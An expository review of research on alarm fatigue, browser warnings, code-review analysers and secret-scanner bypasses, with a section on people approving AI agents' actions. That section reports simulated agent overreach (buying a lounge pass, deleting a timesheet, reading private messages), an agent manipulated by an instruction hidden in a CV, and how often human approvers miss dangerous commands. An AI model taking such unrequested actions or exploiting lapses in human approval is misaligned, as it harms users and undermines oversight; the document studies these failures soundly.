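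Inattention can also spread from one warning to another that resembles it. Weinberger and Felt describe a simulated phishing study in which people who recognised a warning were more likely to ignore it. One participant ignored a warning that would have protected them because it "looked like warnings I see at work which I know to ignore". In a study of warnings about PDF downloads, 55 of 120 participants gave desensitisation as a reason for ignoring them. If a company uses the same dialog box for a new, accurate gate as for an old, noisy one, people may treat the two alike from the first day.

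### Rare targets

People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered images for a target. The volunteers missed about 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did, although the targets were no harder to see. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it worries people who run baggage and breast-cancer screening, where almost no images contain a target.

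Sawyer and Hancock looked for the same effect in e-mail security in *Hacking the Human* (2018). Participants in a simulated office job handled 300 messages, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were most likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the mail. A defence that filters out most attacks therefore leaves its users worse at recognising the rest.

The low-prevalence effect, like the cry-wolf theory, is a reason to reduce false alarms, even though gates that stop fewer changes give people less practice. Prevalence here means the share of harmful items among those a person inspects, and at a gate the person mostly inspects what the gate has stopped. Fewer false alarms make real harm more common among those items. The worst case is a rule that a person must approve every change. In the earlier example of 10,000 changes, only 0.2% were harmful, a fifth of the lowest rate in either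 experiment.

### Browser warnings in the laboratory and in use

A browser's certificate warning works much like a security gate. It blocks the page until the user turns back or overrides it, and browser makers can count the overrides. In *Crying Wolf*, Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009) showed such warnings to 100 people as they looked up information online. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports that 90% of the participants using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7 clicked through to their bank's site, compared with 55% of those using Firefox 3, which had a different warning. On a library site, the figures were 95% for Firefox 2, 100% for Internet Explorer 7 and 60% for Firefox 3. People were slightly more careful with their bank than with a library, but the design of the warning made a much larger difference.

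The laboratory setting probably inflated these rates. When other researchers repeated the study, over 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through the warning, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In an earlier experiment with 57 people, 53% clicked through overall, but only 36% of those logging in to their own accounts did.

Akhawe and Felt recorded how people responded to over 25 million Chrome and Firefox warnings during ordinary use in the spring and early summer of 2013. Firefox users clicked through 7% of malware warnings and 9% of phishing warnings, while Chrome users clicked through 23% and 18%. Nearly all of these malware and phishing warnings were correct. Users of both browsers clicked through a larger share of certificate warnings, which are often false, at 33% in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. The cry-wolf theory predicts this difference,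 but the warnings also differed in wording and in the danger they described.

The gap between 33% and 70% for the same kind of warning has several possible causes. Firefox's page included a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted". Chrome also didn't let users override warnings on some important sites, such as PayPal, so its figure left out some of the cases where people would have been most careful. Akhawe and Felt calculated that this restriction could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. Google's researchers later changed the text and layout of Chrome's warning, which raised the share of users who heeded it by 25 percentage points, according to Weinberger and Felt's summary of the work. But Chrome users still heeded an exact copy of Firefox's warning less often than Firefox users did.

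Making warnings harder to override seems to have achieved little. Firefox required three clicks to pass a certificate warning, and about 85% of users who reached the third went ahead. Chrome users clicked through malware warnings more often than Firefox users, even though Chrome required two clicks and Firefox only one. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make a single decision when they first see the warning, and that further clicks don't change it. Offering more information didn't help either, since users opened Chrome's explanatory text for only 1.6% of its certificate warnings.

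The timing data are consistent with fatigue. Chrome's most common certificate error was an untrusted issuer. Users clicked through 82% of these warnings, and in about half of all cases they did so within 1.7 seconds. For expired certificates, the least common of the three main errors, they clicked through 57% of warnings, and in about half of all cases they did so within 2.7 seconds. However, the errors differ in more than frequency. A site with an untrusted issuer triggers the warning on every visit, while an expired certificate may surprise someone who has used the site for years.

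### How long to remember a decision

Chrome at that time discarded an override when the browser closed, so a person who used a misconfigured site every day might have to approve it every day. Weinberger and Felt tested the effect of keeping overrides for longer. They randomly assigned Chrome users to six policies, waited three months so that even the longest approvals could expire, and then recorded about 1.6 million warnings over 28 days. They measured adherence, the share of warnings that people heeded, and regret, which is how often someone who had overridden a warning heeded the same warning when it came back after the approval had expired.

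| Chrome remembers an override for | Adherence | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| The browser session | 56.4% | 16.0% |
| One day | 63.0% | 15.7% |
| Three days | 66.8% | 17.4% |
| One week | 69.9% | 20.6% |
| One month | 74.4% | 25.6% |
| Three months | 75.3% | 25.9% |

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing re-approval directly. Asking less often raised adherence by up to 19 points, nearly as much as the complete redesign of the warning had. Google would accept at most a five-point increase in regret, which ruled out intervals of a month or more, so it chose one week. After Google released that policy in September 2015, adherence among Chrome users in general was 72% and regret was 18%.

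The adherence figures can't establish that people who saw fewer warnings paid more attention to each. Remembering a decision for longer mainly removes repeat warnings that people would have overridden anyway, which raises the adherence rate by itself. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times. Her click-through rate is 90% if the browser warns her every time and 50% if it stores her first decision, although she behaves the same way in both cases. The same effect could explain the entire one-week result. If the policy removed 44% of the overridden warnings and changed nobody's behaviour, adherence would still rise from 56% to about 70%. Weinberger and Felt only hope that fewer needless warnings will restore attention over time.

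The regret figures are a better guide to whether asking again is worthwhile. After a day, about 84% of people gave the same answer, so daily re-approval interrupted about six people for each one who changed their answer. After a month, about a quarter changed their answer. Some may have realised that the site was unsafe, while others may just have needed it less. Low regret is ambiguous too, because it could mean that the first decision was right or that people had stopped reading. Weinberger and Felt call regret an imperfect measure that is useful for comparing policies.

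Their design also made re-approval depend on events as well as time. Chrome stored a fingerprint of the faulty certificate with the approval and deleted the approval as soon as the site presented a valid certificate. If someone clicks through a warning on an attacker's café Wi-Fi and later connects to the site from home, the valid certificate cancels the approval, so a second attack would trigger a new warning even within the week. GitHub's option to dismiss a code approval when the code changes follows the same principle. In both cases, a new request signals that something has changed, unlike a request triggered only by the passage of time.

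### From these participants to engineers

Engineers know more about their systems than the students in these experiments did, but knowledge doesn't always make people heed warnings. Akhawe and Felt compared ordinary users with those on Linux or early test versions of the browsers, whom they assumed to be more technically skilled. Linux users clicked through 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9% for Windows users, although Linux offers no extra protection against phishing. Users of Chrome's daily test version clicked through 55% of malware warnings, compared with 23% on the standard version. However, Linux users clicked through Chrome's malware warning less often than Windows users did. The air traffic controllers are the best evidence that skilled people can keep responding properly, although they could see the aircraft for themselves.

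Deadlines probably make matters worse. Besides their own result on workload, Manzey and colleagues cite earlier work by Bliss and Dunn in which a heavier load from other tasks strengthened the cry-wolf effect. The payment scheme Manzey and colleagues used also rewarded caution more than most workplaces do. A student earned 1.5 points for each chemical order and lost two for each wrong decision about a container, so the two tasks mattered about equally and the penalty was certain. An engineer who holds up a release faces the consequences that day, while the harm from a bad override may come months later or fall on another team.

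The laboratory participants could ignore an alarm but could not switch it off. The nearest equivalent to switching one off is Firefox's checkbox for storing a certificate exception permanently, which was ticked by default. Users unticked it in about 21% of cases and otherwise left a permanent exception in place. Few people would have looked for that setting if it had been unticked by default, and engineers who want to suppress a scanner's rule usually have to write the exemption themselves. But they also have a stronger reason to do so, because they meet the same rule every week.

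The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment did better with no alarm than with one that raised many false alarms, so it would have made sense for them to switch it off and read the gauge themselves. An engineer who removes a dependency scan has no comparable gauge and is unlikely to find vulnerable packages by reading her own code.

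## Experiments on people approving AI agents' actions

Users of coding agents often can't independently judge the actions they are asked to approve. They didn't write the command, may not know why the agent proposed it, and have to answer before the work continues. Most experiments on this situation date from 2026, and the two that measured refusals most directly gave very different results. In one, people refused about one in seven dangerous commands. In the other, people who were asked to approve every action refused about three in five of those that went beyond their instructions.

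### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's August 2026 post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, describes the larger experiment. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with the auto mode classifier's decisions on the same commands.

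The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers did not refuse, and let through six that they did. The other numbers in the table can be calculated from these.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

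Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone. If their errors had been unrelated, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, rather than six. The commands the classifier missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to recognise too. The combined total assumes people would behave the same way with a classifier in place. They might read more carefully if it left them only a few prompts, or less carefully if they trusted it to catch everything.

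The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Habituation, the cry-wolf effect and limited attention all predict this decline, since the earlier prompts were repetitive and, presumably, harmless.

However, Anthropic does not state how many testers were in the early and late groups, or whether the dangerous prompt was placed at random. If it appeared after a fixed time, for example, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would have been the fastest, and fast approvers may refuse less at any point in a session. The decline could then partly reflect differences between people. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), an analysis of code review records, offers some support for a real change within individuals. It found that people approved more of AI agents'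 code as they gained experience of reviewing it.

Even if the decline is real, it accounts for only about 36 of the 910 approvals. If the testers had refused 17% of dangerous commands throughout, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143. They were already approving most dangerous commands early in the session. They may have brought a habit of approving with them, or the early prompts may have given them little reason to read closely.

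With so many testers, chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two points either way, but the study's design is a larger source of doubt. Anthropic published the result a week before it began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, so it had an interest in showing that the classifier did better than people. The post does not list the dangerous commands. Anthropic designed the classifier to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, so a test made up of such commands would favor it. The gap between the classifier and people might have been smaller for commands that look harmless but contradict what the user asked for.

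The testers also had no code or data of their own at risk, which may have made them readier to approve. The laboratory setting seems to have had the same effect with browser warnings. The testers' skill level is also unclear, because they are "paid professional testers" in the post but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, as transcribed by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

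The most important missing figure is how often the testers and the classifier wrongly refused harmless commands. A tester who refused everything would have caught every dangerous command but finished no work. The 13.6% could mean the testers couldn't tell dangerous commands from harmless ones, or that they could but rarely refused anything. If they refused 3% of harmless commands, the overall refusal rate Anthropic reports for ordinary use, their sensitivity (*d*′) would be about 0.8, compared with 2.9 for the scanner in the earlier example.

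### Supervising an assistant for a day

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people who do not work in software. In this preregistered study, also from August, Yan fixed the outcomes and analysis plan before collecting the main data. The 113 participants supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of e-mail and travel arrangements. Of the 18 actions it attempted, 11 were necessary for its tasks and seven went beyond them. These seven, which Yan calls overreach, included buying an airport lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet and reading the user's private messages. Every participant saw the same plain descriptions of the actions.

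Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

| Method | Participants | Average prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model reviews actions and refers some to the person | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person writes rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People asked to approve every action also let 94.1% of the necessary actions through, so they were not simply refusing everything. They may have welcomed some of the overreach they approved. Thirty of the 34 allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. Excluding that action, the group blocked about 68% of the overreach.

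The model referred all seven overreach actions to the person, along with three necessary ones, and allowed the other eight. The 53.9% therefore depends entirely on how people responded when it asked them. Removing the prompts for eight harmless actions raised overreach from 39% to 70% of the prompts, but people did not refuse it more often. This counts against the idea that fewer needless prompts make people more careful. However, the assistant never told participants which approvals had been mistakes, and 18 prompts may be too few to cause fatigue.

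The people who wrote rules chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow", so 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions triggered prompts. People approved 133 of these, and another 15 actions went ahead under "allow" rules. About 90% of the overreach actions that went ahead therefore had a person's approval at the time.

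When prompted, the rule writers approved each of the seven overreach actions more often than either of the other groups did. This may be partly because those most opposed to an action had already chosen "never", so they saw no prompt for it. That can't explain the group's lower protection overall, because the 39.6% figure already includes the actions that "never" rules blocked. Yan could not establish why people approved more after writing rules.

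An "ask" rule only postpones the decision, though it looks cautious. Before the simulated day, participants said what they would want the assistant to do in eight example situations. In 56 cases, a rule writer had answered "never" about an overreach action but later received a prompt for it because of an "ask" rule. They approved the action in 24 of those cases. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked two overreach actions and no necessary ones, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask", as they couldn't know in advance what the assistant would need.

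The four categories may have been too broad for people to commit to. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), an experiment with 16 people, let participants give an agent standing permission within a limited boundary, such as one folder. They chose this in 46% of their decisions, compared with 13% when "Always Allow" covered everything a tool could do. This shows that people will write narrower rules, but not that those rules stop more harmful actions. Some people may also like to be asked. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 39 of 48 participants preferred an agent that asked for confirmation during a task to one that asked only at the end.

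Yan first assigned people to the three methods at random, but then recruited more people only for the rules group, which had fallen behind in size. These later recruits made up 19 of its 35 members. Among the 94 people from the random stage, the rules group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action, compared with an adjusted difference of 20 points in the full sample. The later recruits therefore did not create the result, although the random-stage comparison is imprecise because it includes only 16 rule writers. The difference between the rules group and the group with model review is less certain, because in the full sample it was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

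### What the prompt shows

Yan's descriptions told people what each action would do, but a prompt can leave out the fact that makes an action harmful. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send the auditor `report.csv`. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, but the agent has copied raw invoice data into it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction like this one. Each volunteer saw one of four versions of the prompt.

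| The prompt shows | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Hossain and colleagues also counted approvals of harmless requests, so their results can separate better judgement from greater caution. People were better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones with the fullest prompt than with the shortest (*d*′ rose from about 1.3 to about 1.8). They were also more willing to refuse requests in general, which is why they approved fewer harmless ones.

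Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence may have helped further, but with only 20 people per version, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis and don't say whether they assigned people to the versions at random. The fuller prompts took about twice as long to answer as the shortest, so 100 prompts would take about 55 minutes instead of 27, and users might stop reading long before the end.

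In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested displays for Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent browses the web and works with files for its user. In the last of three studies, each with 12 people, a new display showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often justified doing so by saying that the agent's process had been reasonable.

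Sometimes the user sees no sign of trouble unless the system raises an alert. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had manipulated, for example through an instruction hidden in a job applicant's CV. Fewer than one in ten noticed anything odd when their only protection was a notice at the start, compared with about a quarter when an alert interrupted their work. These figures are rough, because the group sizes in the paper's method and results do not match, and they measure what people later said they had noticed rather than what they refused. They suggest that an interruption works better than a notice, although most people still noticed nothing.

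### Why the refusal rates differ

The people who had to approve each action in Yan's study blocked 59.6% of the overreach, over four times the 13.6% that testers blocked in Anthropic's study. The commands the testers reviewed were supposed to be clearly dangerous, so they should have been easier to refuse than an unrequested lounge pass. Other differences between the studies must have outweighed this.

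One difference is how common the harmful actions were. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, whereas each tester met one dangerous command per session, and people tend to miss rare targets. The formula for the best threshold suggests how large the effect could be. In Yan's study, the people asked to approve each action refused 59.6% of the overreach and 5.9% of the necessary actions, which corresponds to a sensitivity (*d*′) of about 1.8. If only one action in 50 had been harmful, and people had known this, they should have demanded evidence about 31 times as strong before refusing, assuming the consequences of each error were unchanged. With the same sensitivity, they would then have refused only about 5% of the harmful actions.

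The rarity of harmful actions alone could therefore produce a gap of this size, even if people paid just as much attention. It is unclear whether people adjust so strongly, because they would have to learn how rare harm is, and in Yan's study people did not refuse more often when a larger share of the prompts involved overreach. Hossain and colleagues recommend that future studies vary the share of harmful actions while keeping everything else the same, which none of these experiments did.

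The prompts also differed in what they showed. Yan's participants read descriptions such as "Read your private messages", while the testers had to judge a command. Even short commands can be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, fuller information reduced approvals of harmful requests by 31 percentage points. But even the volunteers with the shortest prompts refused 45% of harmful requests, although two-thirds of those requests broke the rules only in combination with earlier steps. Poor information alone probably doesn't explain the testers' 13.6%.

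Yan's participants also had only to approve or refuse actions, and they spent about eight seconds on each one. The testers had come for a coding study, so the prompts probably interrupted other work. In Manzey and colleagues' experiments, extra work made people ignore more alarms.

Yan's opening questions may also have made people more cautious. They covered six of the seven kinds of overreach, asking for example whether an assistant should read private messages without being told to. People approved the seventh, a phone call to the airport, most often, but it was also the least objectionable action.

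Differences in stakes explain less, because neither group had anything of its own to lose. The testers should have had the advantage in skill, if they really were developers. But developers who use agents every day may also have learned to approve without reading. Of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks*, most of whom used agents daily, only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away.

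An ordinary coding session resembles Anthropic's experiment more than Yan's, because harmful actions are rare and the prompts interrupt other work. It is therefore safer to assume a low detection rate in such sessions, even if 13.6% is specific to these testers and commands. Yan's 59.6% is closer to what people can manage when requests are few, descriptions are plain and approving is their only task.

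## Records from code repositories and build pipelines

Unlike most people in those experiments, the engineers in company logs and code histories had real deadlines and would use the same tool again the next day. The most detailed records come from large companies that write their own tools.

### Google's limits on false alarms

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski and colleagues, 2018) describes three failed attempts to get Google's engineers to act on the findings of FindBugs, a free static analyser for Java. In 2006, Google began running FindBugs on its whole codebase every night and putting the results on a dashboard, but few engineers visited it. A small team then sorted the new findings by hand and filed bug reports for the most important. During a company-wide effort in May 2009, engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 44% of them, but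 fixed only 16%. Many of the warnings pointed to actual bugs that weren't important enough to fix.

In Google's third attempt, FindBugs posted its findings as comments on changes under review. Google stopped this in 2011, when it replaced its review tool. Engineers had lost confidence in FindBugs because they saw no reason to act on so many of its findings. They could also filter the comments, so two people looking at the same change might see different warnings.

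Sadowski and colleagues call such a finding an effective false positive, meaning any reported issue after which the developer takes no positive action. This includes a correct warning that the developer misunderstands and doesn't act on, but not a mistaken warning that prompts the developer to tidy the code anyway. The false-alert share depends instead on whether the alert was right, so the two measures can differ widely for the same tool.

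Google sets a different limit for each place where an engineer might see an issue.

| Where the issue appears | Effective false positives allowed | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| As a compiler error, which stops the build | None | Easy to understand and fix; concerns correctness, not style |
| As a comment at code review | Less than 10% | Easy to understand; explains how to fix the issue; could improve the code significantly |

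Because engineers can't ignore a compiler error, the first limit has a slightly different meaning and requires that the check never stop a build when the code is correct. One author chose the second limit, 10%, "somewhat arbitrarily" rather than by experiment, and it later turned out to suit developers and match the limits at other companies. There is no level between the two because Google's C++ team had found that engineers ignored ordinary compiler warnings.

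An analyser's comment at code review is formally advisory, but a reviewer can use it to hold up a change. Anyone reviewing the change can click "Please fix" on a finding, and reviewers usually withhold approval until the author has dealt with all their comments. A second button, "Not useful", sends a complaint to the team that owns the analyser. If the ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks exceeds 10%, Google disables the analyser until its authors improve it. Google has rarely had to disable an analyser permanently, but it has several times switched one off while the author removed or reworked the noisiest parts.

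In January 2018, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times, so complaints made up less than 5% of the clicks. The rate of effective false positives could still be higher, because the clicks leave out developers who ignore a finding without complaining.

The definition is practical, but it makes Google's record weak evidence that false alarms cause engineers to ignore checks. An ignored alert counts as an effective false positive whatever the reason, so engineers by definition act on most alerts from an analyser with few effective false positives. One of Google's examples involves no false alarms. In 2014, it introduced a check for calls that pass too many arguments to a text-formatting function. About once a week an engineer reported the check as wrong, but it was right every time, because the function accepts only one kind of placeholder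 and the engineer had used another. The team rewrote the message to explain this, and the complaints stopped.

The limits also reduce protection somewhat. Sadowski and colleagues acknowledge that many serious problems can't become compiler errors because no tool detects them without mistakes, or because the fix would mean restructuring too much code. They don't report how many harmful changes got through as a result, or while an analyser was switched off.

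Few organisations could copy the whole method, because Google keeps nearly all its code in one repository and all its engineers use the same build system. Before a check becomes a compiler error, the people who wrote it run it over the entire codebase, fix every existing case and send the fixes to the responsible teams for approval. After that, engineers see the error only in code they have just written. In Google's surveys, engineers described 74% of the issues flagged at compile time as real problems, compared with 21% of those found in code already in the repository. Part of the difference is probably because tests and reviews had already removed the worst bugs from the older code.

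### How accurate other scanners are

Google's figures are from 2018 and mostly concern simple checks for programming mistakes. Security scanners look for more complicated faults, and recent measurements suggest that some of their rules far exceed a 10% limit on false alarms. In *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026) ran GitHub's analyser CodeQL on 167 versions of open-source Java projects, each with a known vulnerability. The ten rules, out of 124, that raised the most false alarms produced 19,456 alerts that did not match the known vulnerability, covering about 52,000 paths or locations in the code. Only eight of the paths or locations these rules reported did match.

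A mismatch doesn't prove that an alert is false, because the code might contain other flaws. Sajadi and colleagues therefore examined 500 of the reported paths and locations by hand to find out why they were harmless. In 37% of them, CodeQL missed a check or restriction that already made the code safe. In another 29%, the code ran only in a harmless setting, such as a test. A developer who knows the project may recognise either situation quickly, but will have to do so again whenever the rule raises the same kind of alert.

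A single rule, which looks for user input reaching a log file, accounted for 60% of the false alerts. A team could avoid most of these needless stops by keeping such a rule advisory and blocking merges only on its more accurate rules. Sajadi and colleagues chose the noisiest rules from an extended set and scanned whole projects, so a gate that applies fewer rules, and only to new changes, should do better than their totals suggest.

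Published accuracy figures also depend heavily on which alerts they include. Sonar, the company that makes the SonarQube analyser, reports that only 3.2% of more than 137 million issues on which users gave feedback in 2025 were false positives. That figure leaves out issues on which users gave no feedback, so it can't be compared with Google's limit, which counts a lack of response against the tool. In *CodeCureAgent*, Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) had an AI agent judge 1,000 SonarQube warnings, and it classed 30.4% as false. When they checked 291 of its judgements by hand, about 92% were correct.

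### The same analyser overnight and at code review

Developers can leave faults unfixed when an accurate analyser reports them at the wrong time. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes two ways the company used Infer, its analyser for crashes and similar faults. At first, Infer ran once a night over the whole Facebook Android app. The team estimated that fewer than 20% of Infer's reports were false. It picked out 20 to 30 issues and assigned each to the developer who seemed best able to fix it, but the developers fixed almost none of them.

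The team then had Infer comment on each change while it was under review. Developers fixed over 70% of the issues, although the analysis and its accuracy were the same. Facebook gave a figure of around 80% when it announced Infer's public release in 2015.

Twenty or thirty issues are too few for a precise estimate, but chance can't explain the difference. If developers fixed 70% of overnight issues, they would fix at least 10 in a batch of 20 about 98% of the time. Lost trust and habituation are also unlikely explanations, because this was Infer's first deployment and the developers had seen only a handful of its reports.

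Facebook's developers gave two explanations of their own. A report about old code interrupts their current work, and they have to recall how the old code works before they can judge the report. During review, they already have the relevant code in mind. An overnight report may also reach somebody who has nothing to do with the problem, whereas a comment on a change usually reaches the person who just caused it. In the earlier inequality comparing an engineer's effort with the benefits, both explanations concern the effort of handling a report, not the chance that it is real.

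More than the timing changed, though. The overnight run covered the entire app, including old bugs that nobody had minded, while at review Infer normally reported only issues that the code change had introduced. These new bugs may have been worth fixing more often, for the same reason that Google's engineers saw more real problems in new code. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of timing from the effects of relevance and the age of the bug.

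It also doesn't show that accuracy is unimportant, since Infer was fairly accurate in both cases, including the overnight list that failed. Google's third attempt with FindBugs also put the findings into code review, but FindBugs was noisier and engineers lost confidence in its findings.

Review comments also have to arrive quickly. Facebook aimed to have Infer finish within 15 to 20 minutes on average, and Distefano and colleagues warn that if a tool takes an hour or more, its comments may come too late for the review discussion. Once a change has been merged, engineers have to fit any report about it around their other work. According to Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021), one engineer could easily have hundreds of tasks waiting and could miss an important signal among noisy, less important ones.

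Facebook accepted more false alarms for security flaws because a miss could do more harm. Its security analyser, Zoncolan, sends findings on a new change to the security engineer on duty, who comments on the change if she thinks it necessary. This partly offsets the extra false alarms, because the product developer doesn't have to deal with all of them. Distefano and colleagues report that people acted on more than 80% of Zoncolan's findings, and that it detected 43.3% of the company's severe security bugs. The arrangement requires security engineers with time to read the findings, and a small company may not have such engineers.

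### A secret scanner that developers could override

Infer posted comments and relied on developers to respond, but the scanner studied in *Why secret detection tools are not enough* (Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2022) blocked any push that seemed to contain a password, key or other secret. It checked nearly every push at an American software company with more than a thousand engineers, which the paper calls XTech. A developer could override the scanner once by adding a special phrase to the commit message, or permanently by marking the suspicious string in the code or in a settings file.

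The logs from June 2019 to May 2020 show how developers responded to about 142,000 warnings and how many more times, on average, a developer tried to push before a warning was resolved.

| Response | Warnings | Share | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the secret | 37,000 | 26.2% | 6.6 |
| Left out the file or gave up the branch | 32,000 | 22.4% | 2.5 |
| Bypassed the scanner once | 63,000 | 44.2% | 2.6 |
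| Bypassed it permanently | 10,000 | 7.2% | 0.6 |

Developers bypassed 51.4% of the warnings, even though the scanner interrupted them fairly rarely. XTech's engineers made 18 million pushes that year, or about 127 for every warning, so a constant stream of alarms can't explain the bypasses, at least for the average developer. But some developers received many more warnings than others. Among those who received at least one, 20% were responsible for 85% of the bypasses. Rahman and colleagues suggest that these developers may have worked on files that often contain secrets, known less about security or been under more time pressure, but they did not test any of these explanations.

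The attempts suggest that removing a secret was harder than bypassing the scanner. Git keeps earlier versions of a file, so the developer has to rewrite the history as well as delete the secret from the latest version, whereas a one-time bypass takes a single phrase. A few extreme cases inflate the averages, including some with hundreds of attempts that came from copies of other repositories.

To learn why developers bypassed warnings, Rahman and colleagues sent a survey to 451 developers who had used the one-time bypass in the previous week. Each received a link to the warning they had bypassed, and 113 replied.

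| Developer's description of the bypassed warning | Replies |
|---|---|
| Not an actual credential | 50 (44%) |
| Already in the code before this change | 7 (6%) |
| Actual credential, since removed | 16 (14%) |
| Actual credential, to be removed later | 9 (8%) |
| Actual credential that will stay | 16 (14%) |
| Other answer | 15 (13%) |

Rahman and colleagues add the first two rows together and conclude that half of the bypassed warnings were false positives. The second row doesn't belong in that total, since a password that a colleague committed last year may still work. The developers' comments allow a closer count. Of the 50 who said there was no credential, five described a real or possible one, such as one that protected a test system. Of the 15 who gave other answers, nine described something that was not a credential. With these corrections, 54 of the 113 bypasses (48%) were responses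 to false alarms.

In 19 of those 54 cases, the developer had written a dummy password for a test. Without these cases, the figure falls to 31%. False alarms therefore caused between just under a third and a half of the bypasses, depending on whether an alert about a dummy password counts as a false alarm.

These replies also make it possible to estimate how many real secrets got past the gate, which can't be estimated from ordinary override logs. If about half of all bypassed warnings were real, developers let a real secret through in roughly 26 of every 100 warnings. They removed or abandoned the flagged item in another 49. If all 49 were real, developers bypassed about 35% of the real secrets that the scanner caught. If some were false alarms, the proportion was higher. The estimate assumes that the people who replied were typical and told the truth. Developers in an early version of the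 survey worried about being blamed for a security problem, so some may have called real warnings false, which would make the true proportion higher still.

XTech's gate was far more accurate than the scanner in the earlier numerical example, where investigating a stop became worthwhile once 6.25% of stops were real. Its developers still bypassed many real warnings, for reasons related to the other parts of the inequality. Those who meant to leave a credential in place expected little harm, mostly saying that it wasn't used in a released product or that it protected nothing valuable. Rahman and colleagues think developers underestimate this risk, because an attacker can use a minor credential to enter a system and then reach something more valuable.

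Developers who put off removing the credential cited the effort involved. Four didn't know what to use instead, three would have put a deadline at risk, and three had tried to remove it but found it too difficult in the time they had. Two said that removing it would break other teams' services. Only nine people answered this question, and they could choose several reasons, so the answers are evidence of which obstacles exist, but not of how common they are. A ready-made place to store passwords might have helped these people, but a more accurate scanner would not have helped any of them.

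Some developers may have been stopped repeatedly by the same string because they didn't know about the permanent bypass. Seven asked for a way to mark a string as harmless for good, which the bypass already let them do. XTech could have reduced its re-approvals by mentioning the bypass in the warning.

Later scans at XTech rechecked code already in the repository, including anything developers had pushed past the first scan, and company policy required teams to cancel and replace any exposed credential within a set time. These safeguards made an override less dangerous than it would be at a company with only one gate, and XTech's developers may have bypassed the first scan more freely because they knew about them. Companies that use GitHub's push protection could compare the reasons it records for bypasses without running a survey, although someone would still have to check whether those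 reasons were true.

### Suppressions in the code

XTech's one-time bypass applied to a single push, but a suppression stays in the code, where researchers can count it years later. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found 7,357 suppression comments in 46 popular Python projects that use Pylint, an analyser for style and likely errors. That is about one for every 900 lines, though one project had 3,200 and 14 had none. Over a third of the comments silenced warnings about conventions, such as naming, and only 39 (0.5%) concerned security. The study is therefore better evidence of what happens to suppressions over time than of how engineers treat security gates.

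Suppressions generally built up over time in the ten projects that Hu and colleagues studied closely. Some disappeared within months, while others had stayed for more than eight years. In the latest versions, 952 of 1,873 suppressions (50.8%) no longer silenced a warning. Sometimes a developer had corrected the code and left the comment behind. In 99 cases, Pylint's makers had renamed the warning, so the old comment stopped working.

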